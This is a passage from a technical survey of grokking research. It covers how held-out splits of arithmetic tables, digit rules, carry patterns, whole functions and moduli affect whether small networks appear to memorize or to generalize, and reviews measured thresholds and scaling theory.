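Kumar and Sankaranarayanan withhold more than half of the table this way, training only on cells where the difference between the operands is a nonzero square modulo p. Each number therefore occurs (p − 1)/2 times in each position, and each answer also occurs (p − 1)/2 times. They prove that, for primes from 101 upwards, a network's held-out accuracy can rise from 0% to 100% while its training accuracy stays at 100%. The proof requires specially constructed starting weights and, at p = 101, at least 515,302 hidden units.

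They also tried the split at p = 101 with ordinary random starting weights and 512 hidden units. After 40,000 steps, the networks in their two main settings got at most 14 of the 5,050 training cells wrong but had a held-out accuracy of between 25% and 47%, which would count as memorization by the usual rules. The researchers then fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training cells, and it got every held-out cell right. The features were therefore already good enough to complete the table, but the networks' own output layers had not yet learned to use them correctly.

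None of that accuracy came from copying mirror cells, because the split always kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side. Modulo 101, −1 is a square (10² = 100 ≡ −1), so a − b is a square exactly when b − a is. Modulo 103, −1 isn't a square, and the same rule would put one cell of every mirror pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Symmetry-aware coverage would rise from about 50% to about 99%, with almost the same training fraction. An experimenter comparing the two moduli could easily mistake the effect of this overlap for an effect of table size.

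### Numbers that are rare instead of missing

A training split can also make some numbers rare without leaving them out entirely. Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) studied such uneven sampling in *Grokking Explained*, though not on arithmetic. Their first dataset has four classes, each made up of two clusters of points, or subclasses. The centres of all eight clusters are equally far apart. They kept the size of the training set fixed and took fewer examples from one subclass of each class. With 2,000 examples and a sampling ratio of 0.2, for instance, each rare subclass has 84 examples and each of the others has 416.

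With the rare subclasses removed completely, test accuracy plateaued. Including them at a ratio of 0.2, and in some runs as little as 0.01, led to late generalization. In a second dataset, where subclasses of the same class lie closer to one another than to those of other classes, the networks grokked even with some subclasses completely absent. An unseen subclass in this dataset resembles familiar ones with the same label, whereas an unseen number in a one-hot encoding resembles no other number.

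Carvalho and colleagues conclude that a shift between the training and test distributions is a key factor in grokking, and that small training sets cause grokking only by producing such a shift. Their experiments show that the make-up of a training set can decide whether a network generalizes late, even when the number of examples stays the same. The broader claim is much less secure, because their networks also grokked on small training sets with no deliberate imbalance. They attribute this to a shift caused by sparse data, but any finite sample differs somewhat from the distribution it comes from, so the claim becomes hard to test.

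They also multiplied all the starting weights by 8 in every experiment. Large starting weights can delay generalization by themselves, as Manning-Coe and colleagues showed on modular addition, so the uneven sampling may only lengthen a delay that the large weights already caused. Grokking also occurs with random splits of the addition table, in which no number is systematically rare. A more direct test would train on that table with ordinary starting weights and make some rows rarer than others while keeping the number of training cells fixed.

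## Withholding numbers written in digits, carry patterns and whole functions

If a network reads 457 as the three symbols 4, 5 and 7, it can be tested on that number after seeing all three symbols in training. Withholding 457 therefore tests something different from withholding a row of the modular table, where the missing number has its own untrained weights. Withholding carries or functions also differs from withholding a row, because carries are combinations of digits and a network can infer a function such as 3x + 5y from examples. In each case, the result depends on which parts of the withheld item still appear in the training data.

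### Ordinary addition as a rank-2 matrix

In the table for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around, row a is a, a + 1, a + 2 and so on. This is a times the list 1, 1, 1, … plus the list 0, 1, 2, …. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of lists needed to build every row by scaling and adding, so this table has rank 2 at any size. Wrapping around breaks the pattern, and the table for (a + b) mod p has rank p, the highest possible.

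Low-rank matrix completion means filling in missing cells using only the assumption that the rank is low. In a rank-2 matrix, any three rows and three columns form a block whose determinant is zero, so eight cells of the block usually determine the ninth. Here is the block for rows 1, 4 and 6 and columns 0, 2 and 5, with one cell missing:

| | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **4** | 4 | 6 | 9 |
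| **6** | 6 | 8 | x |

The determinant is 66 − 6x, so x must be 11, which is indeed 6 + 5.

This method can't recover an empty row. If row 6 has no training cells, it could be 6, 7, 8, … or 0, 0, 0, … or 1, 3, 5, …. Any row that starts at u and rises by v at each step keeps the rank at 2, and the other rows give no information about u or v. Two cells from row 6 would determine both.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared a small transformer with a standard matrix completion algorithm on the 100 × 100 table for numbers of up to two digits. Both began to fill in the table almost perfectly at about 1,500 random training cells, or 15% of the table. This suggests that the transformer might be doing something like matrix completion, but two methods can need similar amounts of data for different reasons. The two methods perform differently when some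 rows contain no training cells.

### Excluded numbers

For this test, Lee and colleagues used sums of numbers with up to three digits. Their transformer, with about 10.6 million weights, read and wrote one character at a time. The standard training set contained 10,000 sums, 1% of the million possible pairs. It overrepresented short numbers and had equal shares of sums for each number of carries.

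The network was trained to write answers either in normal order or in reverse, where 128 + 367 gives 594 instead of 495. Reversing lets the network write the last digit first, as in column addition, where each step needs only two digits and the carry from the step before. To write the first digit first, the network has to use every digit at once, because a carry can start in the last column and reach the first. With nothing withheld from training, the network reached 99.97% accuracy with reversed answers and 87.18% with normal ones.

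The researchers then randomly excluded 100, 200 or 500 of the 1,000 numbers from training. With reversed answers, accuracy stayed at about 100%, both overall and on the excluded numbers. Excluding 500 numbers from both positions removes three-quarters of the table, and every cell that involves an excluded number lies in an empty row or column. Matrix completion can't recover those cells, so the transformer must have used another method. A one-hot network with 500 missing rows would average at most 0.2% on them, by the swap argument of the previous section.

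The transformer did so well because the excluded numbers were made up of digits it had seen in the same places. Of the 1,000 numbers, 100 end in 5, and the chance that a random choice of 500 excludes all of them is below one in 10³⁰. Although the rows for the excluded numbers were empty, the training set still contained the digit combinations the network needed. For example, if 457 never occurs in training, the network can still learn each step of 457 + 128 from other sums: 7 + 8 gives 5 and carries 1, 5 + 2 + 1 gives 8, and 4 + 1 gives 5.

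### Excluded digits

In a harder test, Lee and colleagues removed the digit 5 from one place and left it in the other two. The table gives accuracy on sums with a 5 in the affected place:

| Place without a 5 in training | Reversed answers | Reversed, nothing excluded | Normal answers | Normal, nothing excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 66% | 99.90% | 76.70% | 87.50% |
| Tens | 94.20% | 99.95% | 78.50% | 88.65% |
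| Hundreds | 85.45% | 100% | 83.45% | 91.80% |

The last digits of the sums form an addition table modulo 10. Keeping the digit 5 out of both operands during training empties one row and one column of that table, or 19 of its 100 cells. Guessing the last digit in those cells would be right about a tenth of the time. The network got 66% of the whole sums right, so it must have transferred something from the rest of its training.

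The symbol 5 still had trained weights because it occurred in the tens and hundreds places, where 5 + 3 also gives 8 when no carry comes in. The network could also have reached some answers by elimination, as with a single missing row of the modular table. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Almost all of the lost accuracy came from sums with the missing digit. About 19% of random sums have a 5 in the last place of at least one operand, and failing on 34% of those lowers overall accuracy by 6.5 points. The observed drop was 6.7 points, from 99.97% to 93.31%. Overall accuracy of 93% could easily be mistaken for slightly imperfect addition, even though a third of the sums with the missing digit were wrong.

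### Two hundred digit rules

Column addition needs only 200 rules, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1. Each rule gives an output digit and an outgoing carry. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* tests a baseline that stores the rules it finds in the training sums and applies them column by column, but cannot work out a rule missing from those sums.

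On a random 80/20 split of the 10,000 two-digit sums, the baseline gets every held-out sum right. The rarest rules, those for the tens column with an incoming carry, each occur in 45 sums. The chance that all 45 sums for a given rule are held out is 0.2⁴⁵, or about 4 in 10³², so a random split almost certainly leaves examples of every rule in the training set.

Splits that withhold rules give very different scores. The last column of the table shows a version of the baseline that also uses each rule with its two digits swapped:

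| Split | Baseline accuracy | With swapped digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80/20 | 100% | 100% |
| Some pairs of last digits withheld | 0% | 85.0% |
| Some combinations of tens digits and carry withheld | 0% | 70.1% |
| Sums with sustained carrying withheld | 0% | 0% |
| One order of the operands withheld | 9.1% | 100% |

The mirror problem also arises with digits. A split can withhold 7 + 8 in the last place but leave 8 + 7 in training, so a lookup program that ignores order still gets most of the test right. Only the split by carry chains makes the program fail completely whether or not it ignores order. The paper tested the baseline on these splits, but not a trained network, so the results show what each test can detect, not how networks perform on it.

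Making a carry pattern rare is a milder test than withholding it. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on random sums of two, three or four numbers below 1,000 and tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. Accuracy was 99.99% with two numbers, 99.48% with three and 95.17% with four.

Such sums also become much rarer in the training data as the number of numbers being added grows. About one in eight random sums of two numbers has this pattern, compared with one in 170 for three numbers and one in 9,400 for four. A million random four-number sums include only about 107 with the pattern. The comparison doesn't show whether the lower accuracy comes from this rarity, the greater difficulty of longer sums, or both.

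### Digits in places that training left empty

The networks in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* trained on all 10,000 two-digit sums, so no digit rule was missing. The test was whether they could use the rules in a new place. The first networks had one layer and represented each symbol with 16 numbers:

| Training data | Two-digit sums | The same sums written with three digits | True three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds |
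|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit format | 92.0% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Both formats | 58.9% | 44.3% | 0.00% |

Rewriting sums such as 49 + 07 as 049 + 007 reduced accuracy to almost zero, although the numbers were the same. Training on both formats improved accuracy on the rewritten sums, but those sums were then part of the training data. These tiny networks hadn't fully learned their training sums either, so some of the errors come from their limited size.

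The failure on true three-digit sums has a more specific cause. When every operand is below 100, the operands' hundreds digits are all 0 and the answer's is 0 or 1. The training data therefore fit two rules equally well, "add the hundreds digits" and "write 1 if a carry arrives". The networks' scores for the possible digits strongly favoured the second rule. Training on sums chosen to contradict that rule reversed this, but the same amount of extra ordinary data did not. Exact accuracy still reached only 2.5% to 4.5%, because the lower digits were now often wrong.

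Training larger two-layer networks on further rounds of targeted examples raised accuracy to between 80% and 86% on the three kinds of three-digit sum. By then, the researcher had added training data for each type of error in turn, so we can infer little from this result about how the networks would generalize from two-digit sums alone.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, derive the same kind of failure for longer numbers. They consider a transformer with a separate learned vector for each position, trained without limit on sums in which the longer operand has n digits. Their theory predicts that it will add shorter numbers correctly but ignore digits beyond the nth, computing (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ).

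On modular addition, a network that ignores some digits can appear to generalize perfectly. Xu and colleagues trained networks on four-digit numbers and tested them on longer ones. With modulus 100, accuracy was 100% on numbers of five to nine digits, because only the last two digits affect the answer. With modulus 101, it fell to 0% on five-digit numbers. Since 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, ignoring the fifth digits shifts the answer by their sum, which is between 1 and 18, so the answer is always wrong. On six-digit numbers, ignoring the extra digits sometimes shifts the sum by 101, which leaves the remainder unchanged, and accuracy rose to 1.2%.

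The networks with moduli 100, 101 and 150 all behaved as if they dropped the extra digits in longer numbers, but in a test on such numbers, the network with modulus 100 would appear to generalize and the one with modulus 101 would appear to fail. With modulus 150, dropping the extra digits doesn't change the answer when their sum is a multiple of 3, and that network scored 33.2% on five-digit numbers.

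According to Xu and colleagues, a network trained only on pairs of full-length numbers with leading digits above about 5 fails on shorter numbers. Their usual training sets avoid this failure because one operand can be short, with zeros in the higher places.

Accuracy can even depend on where the whole sum sits on the line. The baseline in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* got 96.8% of held-out sums modulo 97 right when they began at the usual position. Across seven starting positions it averaged 14.9%, with 99.0% at the training position and about 1% at each of the other six. The random split of number pairs did not reveal this failure, because it put every training and test sum in the same place. A network trained with starting positions from 10 to 70 got at least 97% right at the tested positions from 16 to 64, but only 5.7% at position 0.

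### Whole functions withheld

The experiments described so far withhold parts of a single operation, but He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, withhold whole operations. They use the functions z = ax + by modulo 29, which differ only in the values of a and b. There are 29² = 841 such functions, each with its own table of 841 cells.

The network receives a series of up to 32 examples (x, y, z) from one function, but not a or b, and has to predict each z from the examples before it. Its weights stay fixed during testing, so it must identify a new function from the examples alone, an ability known as in-context learning.

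The researchers split both the functions and the inputs (x, y) into training and test sets, which gives three kinds of test and four verdicts:

| Verdict | Training functions, new inputs | New functions, training inputs | New functions, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorization | fails | fails | fails |
| In-distribution generalization | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Out-of-distribution memorization | fails | succeeds | fails |
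| Out-of-distribution generalization | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

A network in the second row would pass a test on an ordinary random split of any training function's table. He and colleagues suggest that the network compares the examples with a stored list of functions and applies the one that fits. This gives correct answers in unseen cells of familiar tables but fails on functions that aren't on the list.

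Six-layer networks could solve new functions when trained on at least 256 of the 841 functions, or about 30%. Larger moduli required more. The paper's chart of the four verdicts shows the best of three seeds, with training stopped early, so it shows what these networks could achieve rather than how a typical run ended.

Stopping early mattered because six-layer networks trained on 256 functions and 60% of the inputs became better at new functions and then worse again as training continued. He et al. attribute the decline to competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits, in which the memorizing circuit eventually dominates because the network has room to store the training functions. With 512 training functions, the improvement on new functions lasted.

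Networks can also succeed on new functions by methods that differ in how many inputs they solve. Suppose p = 5 and the hidden function is 2x + 3y. The examples are (1, 1) → 0 and (1, 2) → 3. The input (2, 4) is twice (1, 2), so its answer is 2 × 3 = 6, or 1 modulo 5. He and colleagues call this method ratio matching, and it works only if an earlier example has the same ratio of y to x. The input (3, 4) has a different ratio from both examples, but it equals 2 × (1, 1) + (1, 2), so its answer is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. This method is called modular regression, and it works for every input once two examples have different ratios.

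Two-layer networks relied on ratio matching, while four-layer networks switched to modular regression as they received more examples. There are 30 possible ratios modulo 29, so a new input has the same ratio as at least one of 31 random earlier examples about 65% of the time. Ratio matching applies to any function in the family, but on its own it would fall short of the 75% that He and colleagues require for success.

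He and colleagues chose the training functions in groups of four, each combining two values of a with two values of b, and gave every function the same inputs in each batch. Training usually stalled when they instead chose functions at random and didn't align the batches. Each value of a occurs on average in about nine of 256 training functions, so a new function usually combines familiar coefficients, much as an excluded number combines familiar digits.

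### Later work on withheld functions

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the setup with 32 to 512 training functions and four seeds per setting. Accuracy on new functions with inputs seen in training was high once there were at least 256 training functions. New functions with new inputs were harder. Networks trained in the usual way succeeded on these across a fairly wide range of settings, but networks trained with a method that learns a probability distribution over all the weights did well only when the training set included most of the inputs.

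In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) studied sequences in which each number x is followed by ax + c modulo m. When the modulus was fixed, a one-layer transformer could continue sequences with unseen combinations of a and c. In a harder version, the researchers withheld the test modulus as well as the values of a and c reserved for testing. The transformer then needed at least three layers and, for good results, training on about m/4 different moduli, or 512 for a test modulus of m = 2,048.

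Tao and colleagues ruled out one shortcut by testing only on sequences that run through all m numbers before repeating. When a sequence repeats within the visible part, a network can continue it by copying, and their networks learned to copy long before they learned the rule. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extends the approach to generators that scramble their output. Networks again handled unseen a and c, but for larger moduli they had to be trained on easier cases first, and the number of visible terms they needed grew roughly with the square root of m.

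*In-Context Algebra* (2025) changes what the symbols mean from one sequence to the next by assigning them at random to the elements of a group, so the network can't learn a fixed meaning for any symbol. After training on cyclic and dihedral groups with up to ten elements, the network achieved near-perfect accuracy on eight-element groups that were not in training. Because a table for eight elements has only 64 cells and a sequence lists 200 facts, most questions will already have appeared with their answers unless the test excludes repeats. High accuracy on a new group is therefore good evidence of inference only for cells that the sequence hasn't yet shown.

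The effect of variety extends beyond modular arithmetic. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that transformers moved from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training tasks increased, including in linear regression and in predicting draws from urns.

### What each split can rule out

A random split of cells mainly rules out a network that has stored its training cells and does nothing else. The other designs rule out more specific explanations, and each leaves some of its own:

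| What the experimenter withholds | What high accuracy rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells of one table | Storing training cells and guessing elsewhere | Partial copying from mirror cells, or a method that works only for this table |
| Whole numbers written in digits | A separate set of weights for each number; rank-2 matrix completion | A stored list of 200 digit rules |
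| One digit in one place | Separately stored digit rules for each place | Transfer from other places, or elimination |
| Pairs of digits | A stored list of the digit rules seen in training | Copying the rule for the swapped pair |
| Carry chains | The same stored list, even with swapped pairs | A general carry rule learned from shorter chains |
| Numbers with more digits | Rules that work only in the trained places, if the extra digits affect the answer | Ignoring the extra digits, if they don't affect it |
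| Functions ax + by | A stored list of the training functions | A method that works only within this family of functions |
| Moduli | A method built for one fixed modulus | Copying, if the test sequences repeat |

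## How the modulus and the number of terms change the verdict

A training fraction of 30% gives a network more to work with on a large table than on a small one. The number of cells grows with p², but the numbers of rows, columns and answers grow only with p. Each row, column and answer therefore has about αp training cells:

| At α = 0.3 | p = 23 | p = 59 | p = 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the table | 529 | 3,481 | 12,769 |
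| Training cells | 159 | 1,044 | 3,831 |
| Training cells per row, column or answer | 6.9 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| Columns in which two given rows both have training cells | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Training cells divided by 3p − 3 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 11.4 |

The shared columns matter because they let a reasoner compare two rows directly. The last line compares the size of the training set with the fewest cells from which linear equations can complete a relabelled addition table. By both measures, 30% of the table for p = 113 provides about five times as much evidence per symbol as 30% of the table for p = 23. No split can close that gap because each row of the smaller table has only 23 cells.

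A larger modulus also makes the task harder, because the network has more answers to choose from and the points on each circle of a Fourier solution lie closer together. For someone who knows only that the table is a Latin square, the minimum needed to fill in the rest stays at a quarter of the cells, whatever the table's size. Counting alone therefore doesn't show how the fraction that a network needs changes with p.

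### How the required fraction should scale

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives different rates for early and late training in a network with one hidden layer, quadratic activations, and one-hot inputs.

Early in training, the weights of a wide network move so little that it behaves like a kernel method. Such a method uses a measure of similarity between inputs that is fixed before any data is used, and it predicts with a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training inputs. With one-hot inputs and random starting weights, renaming the numbers makes no difference on average, so the same kind of similarity measure has to work for every relabelled addition table. A predictor built from n training examples can combine only n similarity functions, which is too few to fit so many different tables.

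Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method of this type can generalize only if it trains on at least a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large p is. With fewer examples, it can still fit them perfectly, so a network in this stage would look as if it had memorized them.

Later in training, the weights move further and the network learns its own features. For this stage, the theory applies to networks that fit the training data while keeping their largest weight small. When such a network chooses among p answers, about p^(5/3) training cells are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. As a fraction of the p² cells, this is p^(−1/3), so doubling p lowers the sufficient fraction by about 21%. These figures are upper bounds, so networks might need fewer cells.

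The same paper has a stronger result for a version of the task in which the network receives a, b and a proposed answer c, and outputs p if c is right and 0 if it is wrong. About p² of the p³ possible triples are enough, again apart from logarithmic factors. One triple in p is a true sum, so a random sample of that size contains only about p true sums, close to the p ln p cells needed just to cover every row.

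Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments with six moduli from 113 to 613 supported the p^(5/3) rate. The similarity measure implied by the network's current weights hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically, as the two-stage theory predicts. With small enough starting weights, the delay between training and test accuracy disappeared.

A lower rate may be possible. Gu and colleagues estimate, without proof, that minimum-norm solutions need about p^(3/2) cells, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, the required training fraction would fall by 29% each time p doubles. They leave a rate close to p as a separate goal.

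### Measured thresholds

The perfect runs of Gu and colleagues at p = 113 and p = 211 come from a search at four moduli. In steps of one percentage point, they looked for the lowest training fraction at which all five training seeds succeeded:

| p | Lowest successful fraction | Training cells | Cells per row | Cells divided by p^(5/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33% | 728 | 15 | 1.19 |
| 79 | 25% | 1,560 | 20 | 1.07 |
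| 113 | 23% | 2,936 | 26 | 1.11 |
| 211 | 20% | 8,904 | 42 | 1.19 |

Between p = 47 and p = 211, the fraction falls by an average of 21% each time p doubles, as the p^(5/3) rate predicts. The match is partly luck, because the fall is about 31% per doubling up to p = 79 and only 15% after that, and four rounded measurements can't determine a curve. The networks also used a different activation function and penalty from those in the theory.

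The networks needed nearly three times as many cells per row at p = 211 as at p = 47, which rules out the simple explanation that a network needs a fixed number of cells in each row. Under that explanation, the required fraction would fall in proportion to 1/p, from 33% at p = 47 to about 7% at p = 211. Some of the increase in cells per row may come from the limit of 80,000 training steps, since larger tables can take longer to learn.

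Another large study, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no fall. It applies a method physicists use to find phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a certain temperature. Such changes are sharper in larger systems, so physicists compare several sizes and look for a point that all of them share. Here the modulus is the size and the training fraction replaces temperature.

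They trained two-layer transformers on 13 primes and ten fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. For each network they measured how far its internal responses to held-out cells were concentrated in a few directions, as they would be if it represented numbers on a few circles. The measure is the logarithm of the variance in the five largest directions divided by the variance in all the others. They then calculated

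U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is this measure and the angle brackets are averages over the seeds. At a phase transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same training fraction.

The curves crossed near 39%. In a second experiment with six primes from 149 to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, they crossed near 42%, with no significant drift as p grew. The change also became steeper at larger p. Networks should therefore give mixed results over a wide range of fractions when the modulus is small, while a few percentage points can separate clearly different outcomes when it is large.

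A fixed boundary is hard to reconcile with a required fraction that falls as p grows. At the p^(5/3) rate, the boundary should have dropped by 28% between p = 149 and p = 397, from about 42% to 30%. But Bi and colleagues measured the geometry of the network's responses instead of its accuracy, and the two may change at different training fractions. At p = 211, their boundary is about twice the 20% at which Gu and colleagues' networks got every cell right.

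The fraction needed might also have fallen as the modulus grew if networks on the larger tables had trained for longer. Every network trained for 40,000 steps in batches of 512 cells. At a fraction of 42%, that is about 2,200 passes through the training set for p = 149 but only 310 for p = 397. Networks on the larger tables may have needed a higher fraction because they saw each cell less often.

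### When the table outgrows the network

A larger modulus can also prevent grokking, because it gives the network more to memorize. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures this for modular division with half of the table in training. Storing n unrelated answers takes n·log₂(p + 2) bits, where p + 2 is the number of symbols the network can output. The transformers in the study could store about 0.785 bits per weight. If f is the share of this capacity that the training set would fill, the time to memorize random answers is roughly

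12 · e^(11.1f) epochs.

A network with 400,000 weights has a capacity of about 314,000 bits. At p = 97, the training answers take up 31,000 bits, or 10% of that capacity, and the formula gives 36 epochs. At p = 199, they take up 151,000 bits, or 48%, and the formula gives about 2,500 epochs. The network still has room for them, but it may learn the general rule before it has memorized them, in which case the verdict would be comprehension instead of grokking.

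Broadly, very small networks in the experiments failed to learn, somewhat larger ones generalized without a delay, and networks above a certain size grokked. The formulas, fitted on primes up to 139, predict that above p = 168 no network will grok consistently, whatever its size. At p = 197 and p = 199, no size the researchers tried showed a delay in all ten seeds, though individual seeds could still grok.

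On a harder operation, x^y, Tian and colleagues found that memorization became rarer and then disappeared as the table grew. They kept the modulus at 1997 and raised n from 97 to 1997, allowing only operands below n, so that each larger table contained all the smaller ones. At each n they trained on half of the table, tried a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and gave each run one of the four verdicts. Comprehension appeared as n rose and then became more common. No run grokked at any n.

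With the modulus fixed at 997 instead, grokking appeared at n = 197, 397 and 597. Tian and colleagues explain this by comparing two table sizes: the size at which the table contains enough information for the network to learn the rule, and the size at which it becomes too large for the network to fit in any way that fails on the held-out cells. On their account, grokking can occur only if the first size is smaller, which they think is true at 997 because the task is simpler. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't measure the task's complexity or the network's capacity.

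A rough estimate of capacity supports part of it. Their network has about 900,000 weights, which could store about 700,000 bits at 0.785 bits each. At n = 1997, storing the two million training answers would take about 22 million bits if they had no pattern. The network can't have memorized them all, so any run that fitted its training data must have found some regularity. The 0.785 figure comes from a somewhat different transformer, but an error of a few bits per weight wouldn't change the conclusion.

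The runs also became shorter. According to the paper, the number of weight updates increases for the more complicated tasks, but its schedule gives 150,000 updates at n = 97 and about 62,000 at n = 1997. Some runs on the large tables might have fitted their training data, or generalized late, with as many updates as the small tables received.

When Tian and colleagues varied the modulus and used every operand below it, memorization again disappeared as the table grew. Grokking occurred mainly at intermediate sizes. An experimenter who tested only the smallest table would conclude that this transformer memorizes x^y, even though it never does so on the largest table.

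### Partial answers in tables of order 64

When the modulus is composite, a network can get part of an answer right without learning the rest. In addition modulo 64, for example, the sum is odd exactly when one operand is odd and the other even, so a network could get the parity right by learning only a 2 × 2 table. Addition modulo a prime has no smaller table of this kind.

Gu and colleagues used this to look inside failed runs. They built tables with 64 symbols in which each symbol stands for several parts that combine separately. Some parts follow addition, such as a single bit added modulo 2, and others follow a random Latin square. With 30% of the cells in training, the median results over six runs were:

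| Parts of each symbol | Full answer right | Chosen bit right |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, and a number added modulo 32 | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| One bit, a number added modulo 4, and a random square of order 8 | 59.4% | 99.2% |
| Two bits, and a random square of order 16 | 1.65% | 98.2% |
| One bit, and a random square of order 32 | 0.33% | 98.2% |
| A random square of order 64 | 0.07% | no such bit |

On the table with one bit and a random square of order 32, the typical network predicted the bit correctly in 98% of the cells it was not trained on. But it got the full answer right in those cells less than 1.56% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, so any of the usual rules would classify it as having memorized its training cells.

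Even accuracy on a chosen bit can miss what a network has learned. If a symbol has two bits, s and t, then s + t is a third bit that also follows addition modulo 2. One network on such a table got the chosen bit right only 46% of the time but another bit right 99% of the time.

More training cells brought out finer parts of the answer. For a table with three bits and a random square of order 8, the medians were:

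| Training fraction | One bit | Two bits | Three bits | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.8% | 84.6% | 39.8% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

The columns other than the full answer show that the network had already learned much of the structure at 20%. The full-answer column alone makes it seem to have learned nothing at 20% and almost everything at 40%.

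A single run can also be misleading. On a table that combined addition modulo 8 with a random square of order 8, final accuracy ranged from 4.27% to 99.24% across runs. For ordinary addition modulo 64, three of the six runs reached at least 99%, and the median of 94.9% implies that the other three finished at about 91% or lower. By the 95% rule, half had generalized and half had memorized. This is unsurprising, because a 30% training split is close to what these networks need to generalize at nearby moduli.

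Small changes to the table matter too. When Gu and colleagues altered answers in the addition table modulo 64, the outcome changed once about 2% to 5% of the answers were wrong, or 82 to 205 of the 4,096 cells. Part of the effect comes from the scoring, since even a network that adds perfectly misses every altered cell in the held-out set. With 5% of the answers altered, it would score about 95%, right at the threshold for counting as generalization.

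### Adding more than two numbers

With N numbers to add modulo q, the table has q^N cells. At q = 257, two numbers give 66,049 cells, four give 4.4 billion, and sixteen give about 4 × 10³⁸. No training set can cover a noticeable share of the sixteen-number table, so a network can succeed only by generalizing from a tiny fraction of it.

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers on sums of 16 to 128 numbers, with moduli from 257 to 974,269. Their interest was cryptography, where some systems rely on sums of this type being hard to undo. Each network saw ten million different sums ten times each. For sixteen numbers modulo 257, that is about 3 cells in every 10³² of the table. (The paper gives 2.76 × 10⁻³¹, which counts the repeats.)

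A prediction counted as correct if its error was no more than 0.5% of the modulus q. On new sums, 99.7% to 99.8% of predictions met this standard for sixteen numbers, and 93% to 96% did for 128 numbers. When q = 974,269, a prediction can be off by 4,871 and still count as correct, though guessing would succeed only about 1% of the time.

None of the networks grokked. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to training on a tiny share of the table, which they say let the networks learn gradually without overfitting. With two numbers, however, a smaller share lengthens the delay before generalization. The training fraction is therefore a poor guide when the number of terms, N, changes. Ten million sums are a negligible part of the table, but they contain every number in every position many times.

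Whether the networks succeeded depended on which sums they trained on. When all sixteen numbers were drawn at random, as they are in the test, only 1.2% of predictions came close enough, which is about what guessing achieves. The successful networks trained on a mixture in which many sums contained a lot of zeros and so had fewer numbers to add. They learned these short sums first and the longer ones later. In most of the holdouts described so far, a difference between training and test examples makes generalization harder, but here the networks failed when both sets were drawn the same way.

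Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, examine the cost of this mismatch. They say that they don't mean it as a criticism, because some way of making training easier is necessary. They prove that

test loss − training loss ≥ ε(1 − 1/q)^N − δ,

where ε is the network's average loss on sums without any zeros and δ is an upper limit on its training loss. The factor (1 − 1/q)^N is the share of test sums without zeros, which is 94% for sixteen numbers modulo 257. If a network does badly on those sums, it will do badly on the test even if its training loss is low.

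The bound doesn't show that training on zeros makes ε large. About 14% of the sums in the training mixture for sixteen numbers have no zeros, and they follow the same distribution as the zero-free sums in the test. If the average loss over the mixture is δ, ε can't exceed about 7δ. For 128 numbers and a very large modulus, zero-free sums make up only 5% of the mixture and the limit rises to about 21δ, so the mismatch could do more harm.

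Kikuchi and colleagues instead propose leaving the inputs alone and changing some of the answers. For a random share r of the training examples, the network has to give the sum modulo Kq instead of modulo q. Suppose q = 97 and the numbers are 60, 80 and 90. They add up to 230, which wraps around twice and leaves 36. With K = 4, the modulus is 388, so the sum doesn't wrap and the answer is 230. If K = 6 and r = 0.4, the average number of wraps falls to two-thirds of its usual value, the same reduction that the zeros produce when N is large.

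With sixteen numbers modulo 257, this method got 93.0% of the answers exactly right after training on 100,000 sums, while the method with zeros got 63.8% after training on a million. With 128 numbers modulo 974,269 and a million training sums, this method's answers were off by at most 5% of the modulus on 97.0% of the test, compared with 9.5% for the method with zeros, which needed ten million sums to reach 93.9%.

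Removing the mismatch may not fully explain the improvement, because the answer modulo Kq also gives the network some information about how many times the sum has passed q, which the usual answer leaves out. Fewer wraps can't fully explain the older method's success. When Saxena and colleagues replaced the zeros with another fixed number, 160 for q = 257, the networks learned just as well. Sums padded with 160s wrap around more often than random ones, because random numbers below 257 average 128.

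The comparison also depends on how long the networks train. Kikuchi and colleagues went through each training set ten times, and with a million sums of 128 numbers modulo 257, the method with zeros did no better than guessing. Saxena and colleagues had earlier gone through a million such sums 100 times, and 92.7% of their predictions were off by no more than 0.5% of the modulus. The setups differ in other ways, but the method with zeros may need more training steps rather than much of the extra data it appears to need.

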